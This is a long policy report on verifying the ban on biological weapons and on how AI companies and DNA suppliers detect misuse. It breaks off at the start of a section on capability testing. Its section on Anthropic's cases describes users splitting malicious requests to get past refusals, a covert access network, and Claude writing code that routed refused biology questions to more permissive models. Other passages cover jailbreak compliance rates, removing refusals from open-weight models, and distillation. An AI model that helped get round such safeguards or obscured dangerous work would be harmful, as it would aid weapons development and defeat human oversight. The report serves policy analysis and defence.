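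The accident raised suspicions, but only insiders revealed how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. American and British officials used Pasechnik's account to press Moscow for access, and in January 1991 they visited four sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian medicine, but their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms. Russia never opened its military biological sites to them, and New Paradigms Forum notes that Vladimir Putin's government has gone back to denying that the programme existed.

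Iraq faced far more intrusive inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required it to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and UN inspectors could enter any site, demand documents and question staff. Iraq admitted only to some military research. Its main production plant, Al Hakam, passed as an animal feed factory, and inspectors who visited it in 1991 could not prove otherwise.

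The inspectors made progress by examining foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrient material in which bacteria grow, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraqi officials could not account for all of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with these agents, and handed over a large store of documents. The inspectors had the Al Hakam plant demolished in 1996.

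Exposing Iraq's programme took four years, powers that no government would grant voluntarily, and a defection, even though Iraq had been defeated and was under sanctions. Inspection still mattered, because the suppliers' records would have been of little use without people in Iraq to ask about the missing imports.

Insiders can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies relied on an Iraqi exile in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological agents. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the UN Security Council. American investigators searched the country after the invasion and found no such laboratories.

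### The protocol of 2001

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq prompted the BWC's parties to look for a better way to check compliance. A group of government experts examined possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and from 1995 an Ad Hoc Group open to all parties negotiated a legally binding protocol. By spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages.

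It had three main parts. Governments would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-containment laboratories and certain other facilities. A new international body would visit some declared sites, chosen at random, to encourage accurate declarations. A party that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation, including at undeclared sites.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the text or any revision of it. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch a government determined to cheat, which would leave the site involved off its declaration, and that visits would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The US pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against routine visits. Many governments, including close American allies, had been willing to finish the negotiation using Tóth's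 text, though China and Iran, among others, had objections. In December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the review conference then under way adjourned for a year.

Supporters of the protocol thought it would make cheating riskier and more expensive and give honest governments a way to clear themselves, though they did not claim it would find every hidden laboratory. People still disagree about whether imperfect inspection is better than none. The supporters' case was strengthened on at least one point in September 2001, when the press disclosed secret American work on a germ bomblet. A duty to declare biodefence programmes might have brought this kind of project into the open and given the Americans a chance to explain it first.

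Inspections of chemical weapons show that checking compliance can work when there are physical things to count. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member countries declare their stockpiles and the plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a staff of about 500, then compare the declarations with what they find. Member countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified the destruction of the last of it in July 2023. In a normal year, they also visit a little over 200 industrial sites.

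Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) vote to stop it. No party asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a search in return. A country can also surrender chemicals and still use chemical weapons later. Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes after joining the treaty in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

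Biological facilities would be harder to inspect than chemical plants for an inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The amount of material entering a chemical plant should roughly match the amount leaving, so a discrepancy may mean that some has been diverted. That check doesn't work for organisms, because they multiply, and a legitimate plant may hold only small quantities of a dangerous agent.

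### Declarations and the working group

Instead, the BWC has an annual exchange of information known as confidence-building measures, which the parties introduced in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Each government reports on matters such as its high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Governments are politically expected but not legally required to submit these reports, and nobody checks them.

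The treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, counted 113 reports in its 2025 annual report, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*. That means about 60 per cent of the treaty's 189 parties (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) submitted one. Governments restricted 74 of the 113, so the public can read reports from only about one party in five. Other governments can read the restricted reports, but independent researchers, who might have time to compare them with other evidence, cannot.

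If someone alleges that a biological weapon has been used, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate. This arrangement does not cover development or production, the stages at which AI would be used.

The working group on strengthening the Convention was meant to reopen the question of verification. By the end of its December 2025 session, delegates had agreed on about half of the chairman's draft report, according to the reporting service CBW Events (2025). Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which ended after one day instead of three. At a February 2026 session, delegates formally agreed to more of the text they had already agreed to informally, Guthrie (2026) reported.

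The August session began with delegates reopening paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. The chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, adjourned early on the first day and told them to think about whether "they want to be serious". Small groups then made better progress. By the close, the secretariat counted 93.5 per cent of the text as agreed formally or informally, but the session adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

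That percentage makes the result look better than it is. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and if the whole report fails, no government is held to the parts it accepted. The group works by consensus, and the chairman had set aside some of the hardest questions, including the role of consensus in the new bodies the report would create. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and a week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC.

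Even if the parties adopted the October 2025 draft from the BWC Working Group in full, they would only set up another working group to develop verification measures, not begin inspections. The new group would consider inspections, remote methods, mandatory declarations and perhaps a dedicated agency, and would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. In August, delegates nearly finished the group's list of topics but did not settle whether its measures could be "legally binding", a phrase that the United States and others questioned.

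The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The parties then hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December, where they will set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the previous review conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether another forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which is free of the BWC's long dispute over technology transfer. But the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would be an awkward forum for checking research and development.

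### The American promise of AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

The White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session, though the session's draft already proposed a group to discuss verification. The United States instead held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), posted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), advertised AI's potential for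 the "implementation, verification, and enforcement" of the treaty.

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed several uses for AI at the event:

- helping governments to compile their annual declarations;
- flagging research that might be a problem;
- monitoring supply chains, and detecting and tracing biological incidents;
- improving the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.

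DiNanno mentioned verification in his closing paragraph but did not connect it to AI. When an NGO representative asked how anyone would establish that an AI system worked well enough for verification, the speakers avoided the question.

The record of the August 2026 session contains no sign that a proposal has followed. When the session opened, delegates had one new working paper, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. The US government may also lack the staff to write a proposal. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration and now relies on a handful of people, some part-time or on loan, according to *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a Washington Post article.

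Assessments of the promise differ on whether to treat it as a technical proposal or a political opening. NTI took the technology seriously, having already recommended using AI to look for signs of high-risk or illicit work, and was preparing a pilot to test methods. But it wanted AI to be part of a broader strategy with better declarations, a stronger secretariat, regular scientific reviews, and national assessments modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts assess a country's readiness for health emergencies at that country's invitation. These four measures would make willing governments more open but would not uncover a hidden laboratory.

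Fluegel did not expect AI to close a fifty-year-old gap in the treaty, and thought diplomats were wasting time picking apart a single sentence. He advised them to use the president's interest to win American support for practical measures, such as giving poorer countries AI tools to prepare declarations. In December 2025 he warned that the opportunity was being lost for lack of follow-up. Later events support his view, and the American delegation was still wary of binding verification in August 2026.

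### What a government's use of AI leaves behind

The US government's idea was to use AI to look for weapons work. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons raises the reverse problem of how to detect a government using AI to develop them.

The most developed proposals for verifying limits on AI rely on tracking computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors and intelligence agencies could find the chips through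 sales records and electricity use, and then monitor their use.

A good biological model can need far less computation. AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, well below the lower of the two limits. If a modern AI chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a server with eight such chips would perform 10²² operations in about 29 days. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same server nearly 800 years, which is why companies build huge data centres for that work. One server fits in a cupboard, draws about as much power as a few homes, and looks like ordinary university equipment.

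The largest biological models are an exception. The biggest version of Evo 2, one of the models in the phage experiment, took around 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, enough to fall under the proposed prohibition. A 2023 order from the Biden administration set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (10²³ operations, against 10²⁶ for other models), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A government could lower the threshold again, but the lower it goes, the more ordinary laboratories it covers. A lower threshold would also miss the route that takes the least computing, which is to download a published model and train it a little further, as the phage team did. Scher and colleagues add that models trained with a given amount of computing become more capable every year as methods improve, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

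Other records would provide little more evidence. A company that runs a chatbot keeps logs of what users ask, and could use them to spot a foreign weapons scientist. But a government with a secret programme can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep the only logs. A developer in the same country is unlikely to report its own government to a rival.

Data might be a better clue. Much biological data is public and free, and downloading it attracts no notice. But public databases hold relatively little on the properties that a weapons designer would care about most. To train a model to predict those properties, a programme would have to buy data or run its own experiments, which need staff, animals, supplies and protected laboratories. Such experiments would leave the kinds of physical traces that investigators looked for in Iraq.

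Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that software could also watch for a facility whose scientists abruptly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. But scientists also stop publishing when they move to a company or lose a grant. And a programme that uses AI may need fewer scientists, which would leave fewer people who might stop publishing or defect. Having fewer potential informants would be a serious loss, since insiders provided the decisive evidence in both the Soviet and the Iraqi cases.

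Governments with large intelligence services already combine such clues and publish their suspicions. According to an American compliance assessment reported by The Washington Times (2025), Washington continues to monitor Chinese biological activities. But third countries cannot easily judge an accusation based on a rival's secret sources, and after Curveball many would want to see the evidence themselves.

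### Why a good detector would mostly raise false alarms

Suppose that governments built a very accurate system to combine all these traces. As an illustration, say that 10 of 50,000 laboratories and plants worldwide belong to secret weapons programmes. The system flags 95 per cent of the guilty sites and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
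| Weapons sites | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| Lawful sites | about 500 | about 49,490 | 49,990 |

The system flags about 509 sites, and 9 or 10 of them are guilty. The chance that a flagged site is a weapons site is therefore

> (10 × 0.95) ÷ (10 × 0.95 + 49,990 × 0.01) = 9.5 ÷ 509.4 ≈ 1.9 per cent.

About 53 of every 54 flags are wrong. Lawful sites vastly outnumber guilty ones, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones. For half the flags to be right, the system would have to wrongly flag about one lawful site in 5,000 instead of one in 100.

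A government that treated an automated flag as proof would accuse hundreds of innocent laboratories. It could also choose which ones to accuse. A country with 2,000 lawful sites and no weapons programme would still have about 20 flagged, and a hostile neighbour could bring any of them to the Security Council and present the flag as apparently neutral evidence. Russia's 2022 complaint about laboratories in Ukraine failed to persuade most of the Council, but a similar complaint supported by automated flags might look more scientific.

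The same system would be valuable for screening. A flagged site is about 93 times more likely to be guilty than a site picked at random, which has one chance in 5,000. Analysts could study 509 sites closely instead of 50,000. If a second method with the same accuracy then checked the flagged sites, about 9 guilty and 5 innocent ones would remain, few enough for people to investigate. That result depends on the two methods making unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same thing, such as a vaccine company suddenly buying a lot of new equipment, the second check removes few of the false alarms.

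The system could also miss a weapons site. If it had a 95 per cent chance of detecting each of ten sites, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of detecting all ten. Finding no sites would therefore not prove that a country has none.

Real systems would probably do worse than this. Historians know the details of only a few secret biological programmes, most of them decades old, so engineers have very few examples for training a detector or measuring its success. A government running a programme would also learn what attracts attention and adjust its purchases, or plant misleading information. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that the software would also tend to flag open countries and pass over secretive ones, because countries that publish their budgets, papers and declarations give it more to find. That might discourage governments from being open.

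The same article recommends that software be used only to produce leads for human analysts, never to reach verdicts. A government whose site raised a concern would receive notice, an explanation and time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, the parties could turn to the consultations that the BWC already provides for. Someone would also have to run the system, and many governments would not trust one owned by the United States or a single company.

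The article proposes starting with a one-year voluntary pilot that uses only declarations and public information. Organisers would judge it by whether declarations became more complete, how many questions it led governments to raise and settle with each other, and whether participants found it fair. The results would show whether governments find such a tool acceptable, but not how many weapons programmes it can detect, because nobody would know how many it had missed.

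## Catching misuse at AI companies and DNA suppliers

A private group that wants a biological weapon has no state laboratory or government protection, so it usually has to buy what it needs. The company that runs an AI model can see any questions the group asks it, and a DNA supplier can see any custom DNA the group orders. These companies don't have an inspector's powers, and nearly all their customers are lawful, but they may notice a private weapons project much earlier than a foreign government could.

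### How an AI company handles a dangerous request

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, and this works best when the request is blunt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking case in which Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user split the work into pieces. A user who is refused can also easily reword the question or take it to another company's model.

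Companies therefore add automatic filters, called classifiers, which are separate AI programs that read a conversation as it happens and block it if it enters a forbidden subject. Anthropic switched on stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and aimed them narrowly at tasks that contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With later models such as Claude Fable 5, it also restricted a wide range of biology questions that have peaceful uses. These restrictions also affect lawful users. One writer complained in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that being switched automatically to weaker models had made it harder to research an article on DNA screening.

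A blocked request may also lead someone at the company to examine the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigations that begin with a suspicious sign from a detection tool, an employee or an outside partner. Investigators then work out what the user did, try to identify who is behind the account, close it, and use what they have learned to improve the safeguards. They can see patterns that a filter may miss, such as activity spread over weeks of messages or several accounts with the same operator.

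Investigators can only review conversations that an AI company has kept. Some business customers use services that promise to store nothing, and a drug company with unpublished research has good reason to want that. Anthropic now considers some storage of conversations necessary wherever it offers advanced biological help.

A company can offer vetted access to biologists whose work the filters would block. It confirms who each biologist is and where they work, then gives them abilities that it withholds from everyone else. The company judges a person and an institution once, instead of trying to guess the purpose of every question. Anthropic believes that such programmes are the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological abilities.

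The company can also refer a case to the authorities. It can close an account, but only police or an intelligence agency can find out whether there is a laboratory and what people are doing in it. Anthropic shares its findings with authorities "where appropriate", so it decides which cases they hear about.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, most of it hacking, fraud, propaganda and surveillance. Five cases concern biology. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform. It describes the researchers as working scientists and does not accuse them of intending harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

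- *Chikungunya.* In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter this mosquito-borne virus in ways that affect how it spreads and how it escapes immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.
- *Bird flu.* A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic judged that the two weaker models the researcher used gave mainly clerical help with a plan still in its early stages.
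- *Orthopoxviruses.* This group includes the smallpox virus. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, for a state-associated laboratory that wanted to study how the viruses suppress immune defences. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- *Venoms.* A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and an AI system to optimise them. The declared goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules act on the body in ways that can cause paralysis.
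- *Toxins.* A researcher redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research programme. Claude helped to write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of some materials vague.

Anthropic could not tell from the science whether any of this was hostile. A study that identifies which gene makes a virus dangerous is equally useful to someone who wants to remove the gene and someone who wants to keep it. The military institute, the hidden locations and the vague progress reports were more suggestive, but they are also weak evidence. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so scientists there have to hide their location to use it, whatever they are studying. Scientists also keep descriptions vague to protect unpublished results.

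Knowing what a scientist believed might not be enough to tell whether their work was for weapons. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

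Anthropic banned the accounts. In the venom and toxin cases, it said it did so because the users had reached Claude from countries where it does not offer service. It could establish the users' locations but not their intentions. A scientist doing the same research from an approved country would not have broken that rule, and the filters had let most of the work through.

In the chikungunya case, investigators traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic had its partners take down the network behind the service and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days, and the service then began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude had written much of the code for this, because the operator presented the task as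 a way to reduce excessive refusals.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not take the five cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

Outsiders cannot check any of this because Anthropic removed the identifying details. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it would sell the vetted access. But several of the facts are embarrassing to Anthropic, including the operator's quick return and Claude's work on the code. A company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left them out.

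Vetting might not have solved these cases either. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional setting, so they could have passed an identity check. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, would go further and deny Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers access to such models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). That would be simpler than judging each institution. But it would also shut out many harmless Chinese biologists while diplomats were asking Beijing to join a ban, and it would add to the long-running dispute in the Biological Weapons Convention over access to technology.

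### Models that run outside the company

Filters, account reviews and vetted access all depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. They do not work on an open-weight model that someone has downloaded, and a user can train such a model further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

Many of the leading open-weight models come from China. ChinaTalk reports that the best Chinese models do about as well as Western ones on tests of dual-use biology but have much weaker safeguards. In September 2025, the US testing body CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The test covered malicious requests in general rather than biology specifically, and companies in both countries have since released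 newer models. CAISI is also an agency of a government competing with China. For models that people run privately, the gap matters less than these figures suggest, because a skilled user can remove the refusals from an American open-weight model too.

Developers can also give an open model some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training it on the closed model's answers. Anthropic first disclosed unauthorised distillation of Claude in February 2026, and says that it has since disrupted further attempts by seven laboratories based in China. Distillation does not copy Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that a copied model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology.

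For many projects, someone who gets advice from an unmonitored model would still need DNA that matches the design, and most laboratories buy their DNA.

### How a supplier checks a DNA order

Researchers can order a piece of DNA by typing its sequence into a supplier's website, and it usually arrives by post within days. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which alerted governments and companies to the risk of misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen their orders and customers.

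Screening software first compares the ordered DNA sequence with databases of known organisms, looking for pieces of dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under US guidance from 2010, which EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes, the software searched for the best match to each stretch of 200 letters. It also compared the proteins that the DNA could encode, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The latest US policy lowers the minimum length to 50 letters, so that the software also checks shorter orders.

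The supplier also checks that the customer is a real person, that the institution exists and that the delivery address belongs to the institution. Someone at the company then has to judge whether the laboratory has a plausible reason to want the material. ChinaTalk considers this harder than the sequence check, and it costs more.

When the software flags an order, an employee reviews the match. Many flagged orders are harmless, because dangerous organisms share genes with mild relatives, and many others come from laboratories whose work is to study dangerous organisms. The employee can ask the customer what the DNA is for, and the company then fills, delays or refuses the order. Until recently, what happened after a refusal was largely up to the supplier. If it told nobody, the customer could try another supplier.

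### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Software that looks for sequences similar to those of known harmful proteins may miss a protein that does the same harm with a different sequence. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins, and ran them through four screening programs of the kind that suppliers use. The programs missed many of them, and some did much worse than others. Before publishing, the researchers told the developers and helped them repair the software, which then caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions that the researchers thought most likely to work.

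The test took place entirely on computers, so "most likely to work" is a prediction, and few of the missed versions may be harmful. The remaining 3 per cent is still a concern because an AI tool can generate large numbers of variants, although a user without a laboratory would not know which worked.

A better screen would flag sequences based on what they do. American rules were due to move in that direction on 13 October 2026, but less than two weeks before that date the promised guidance had not appeared, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). In November the White House gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that sets technical standards, the job of maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and the method for recognising them.

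### The letter of June 2026

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking Congress to make screening of nucleic acid (DNA and RNA) synthesis compulsory (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The foundation organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank (Quartz, 2026). The NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories in the first week, and others signed later.

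They want DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check sequences and customers before delivery. They also want suppliers to record their orders, so investigators could trace a threat to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious. They wrote that Congress should act "this session" and that states should consider their own rules based on existing guidelines.

The letter is narrower than Semafor's description of it as a call for laws to prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons. It proposes no restrictions on AI models, and the duties would fall on DNA suppliers, which made it easy for the head of an AI company to sign. But people in the DNA industry signed too, including the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, two American manufacturers. So did Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI companies' claims. The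 signatories called the evidence on present-day biological risk from AI "genuinely mixed" and argued that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI.

Large suppliers may have a commercial reason to support a law, because they already pay for screening and smaller rivals that skip it can charge less. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, among the risks. But AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that small suppliers can meet a uniform standard cheaply because several screening tools are free. That argument is more convincing for checking sequences than for checking customers, which takes staff time.

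### What American rules now require

In April 2024 the Biden administration made federal life-science grants conditional on scientists buying only from DNA suppliers that screened, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework, and they finished 15 months after his deadline.

The new policy, dated 5 November 2026, also works through federal money but has stronger enforcement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use NIST-verified screening software, check its customers and keep records for at least eight years. The companies that run the software must report flagged orders directly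 to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report any concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, says that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but criticised this gap. Esvelt also fears that someone could get round the minimum length by placing many small orders with different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter an organism's DNA without ordering a synthetic copy. Drew Endy of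 Stanford called the change real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and a later president could revise it.

Only Congress can extend the duty to every buyer. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, and would set up a NIST programme to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Suppliers would also have to undergo audits and support a way to detect orders split among several companies without exposing customers' private data. Fines could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and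 Innovation Act*.

A House bill, H.R. 10197, also has bipartisan support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill left unfinished by the present Congress will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges readers to support S. 3741 but to ask the senators to close gaps that AI-designed sequences could exploit. California legislators are considering a screening bill, AB 1864. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a signatory of the June letter praised the state but warned that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws.

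### Why the last few suppliers matter most

Firms with about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen orders voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk. This offers less protection against a buyer who deliberately chooses a supplier that doesn't screen.

Suppose that 80 of 100 DNA suppliers screen orders perfectly and the other 20 do not screen at all. A buyer who picks a supplier at random avoids screening one time in five, while a determined buyer who keeps trying suppliers until one doesn't screen always succeeds. If 95 suppliers screened, the random buyer would avoid screening only one time in 20, but the determined buyer would still always succeed. Protection against determined buyers therefore depends almost entirely on the last few suppliers, which have the least reason to join a voluntary scheme.

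Reporting refused orders changes this result. A buyer who does not know which suppliers screen orders has a four in five chance of ordering first from one that does. If that supplier refuses the order and tells nobody, the buyer loses a few days. If it reports the order, police may reach the buyer before the buyer finds a supplier that does not screen. Reporting does not help against someone who already knows which suppliers do not screen, and a public list of certified suppliers, which honest scientists need, would make uncertified ones easier to find.

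The real position is probably worse than the figure of 80 in 100 suggests. Large companies are the most likely to screen, so the share of suppliers that screen must be lower than the share of capacity they hold. Screening can also be careless. In 2024 Esvelt and colleagues reported that, in an FBI-approved test, 36 of 38 suppliers, including some that said they screened, had shipped them fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus in response to disguised orders.

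### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A laboratory can buy a benchtop synthesiser and the chemicals it uses, then make its own DNA without any outside company needing to see the sequences. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, so manufacturers had a chance to check buyers, but they could not know at the time of sale what a machine would make five years later or who would be using it.

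The November policy requires any new synthesiser that federally funded scientists buy to have a built-in control that blocks jobs unless verified screening software has authorised them. The machine may work offline only under limited conditions. If manufacturers built the same control into every machine, it would also apply to machines they exported.

Gronvall objects that laboratories already own many machines without such controls. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but does not require it. ChinaTalk argues that, for now, benchtop machines are limited by their cost and the short length of the DNA they produce, and that ordering from a commercial supplier remains easier. Installing controls would therefore be easier in the next few years, before the machines improve and more laboratories buy them.

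### Screening as a first agreement with China

About 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, so an American law would not cover a large part of the market. China has no compulsory national system for screening orders. Two of its largest suppliers, BGI and GenScript, have joined the international consortium, and parts of China's Biosecurity Law could be read as calling for screening.

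Europe has moved further towards mandatory screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen, but it has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Britain's October 2024 guidance was voluntary. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that every £1 spent on screening in the UK would avert £3.50 in losses. That figure must depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a man-made pandemic.

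ChinaTalk proposes that Washington and Beijing take up screening in their talks on AI. Screening would cost AI developers almost nothing, and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it, since a pandemic that began with a mail-order virus would not stay in one country. China may have more to gain, because its AI companies publish more open-weight models, which gives them less control over who uses them. ChinaTalk also distinguishes screening from agreements that work only if both sides act together, such as missile limits, which leave a country weaker if its rival cheats. Screening DNA orders makes a country somewhat safer even if its rival does not screen, so each side would want to do it anyway.

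Compliance would also be easier to check than under most arms control agreements. A government could arrange test orders with suppliers in the other country and count how many the suppliers caught, without entering a laboratory or a military site. The two governments would have to agree on the tests beforehand, because a test order might otherwise look like an attempted crime.

Hopkins suggests a route that needs no agreement. If the United States made screening a condition of selling to American customers, foreign suppliers would have a commercial reason to adopt it everywhere. But a Chinese supplier could screen only its American orders, and Beijing might treat the condition as another trade barrier.

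Neither route would do much to stop a government's own weapons programme, which could buy its own synthesisers or order from a state supplier. Screening is aimed at private violators, and matching laws in the two countries would not be enough to stop them. If a supplier in Boston refused a buyer, the buyer could still try one in Shenzhen unless the two governments also exchanged reports of refused orders. Exchanging those reports would sometimes mean giving a rival government the names of one's own scientists.

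## Testing models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities

Filters, vetted access and DNA screening all cost money and slow down honest scientists. A government that wants AI developers to take such precautions has to say which models need them, and a ban based on capability would depend entirely on that judgment. Evaluators try to identify these models with capability tests, which measure what a model can do at its best.

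### How evaluators build a capability test

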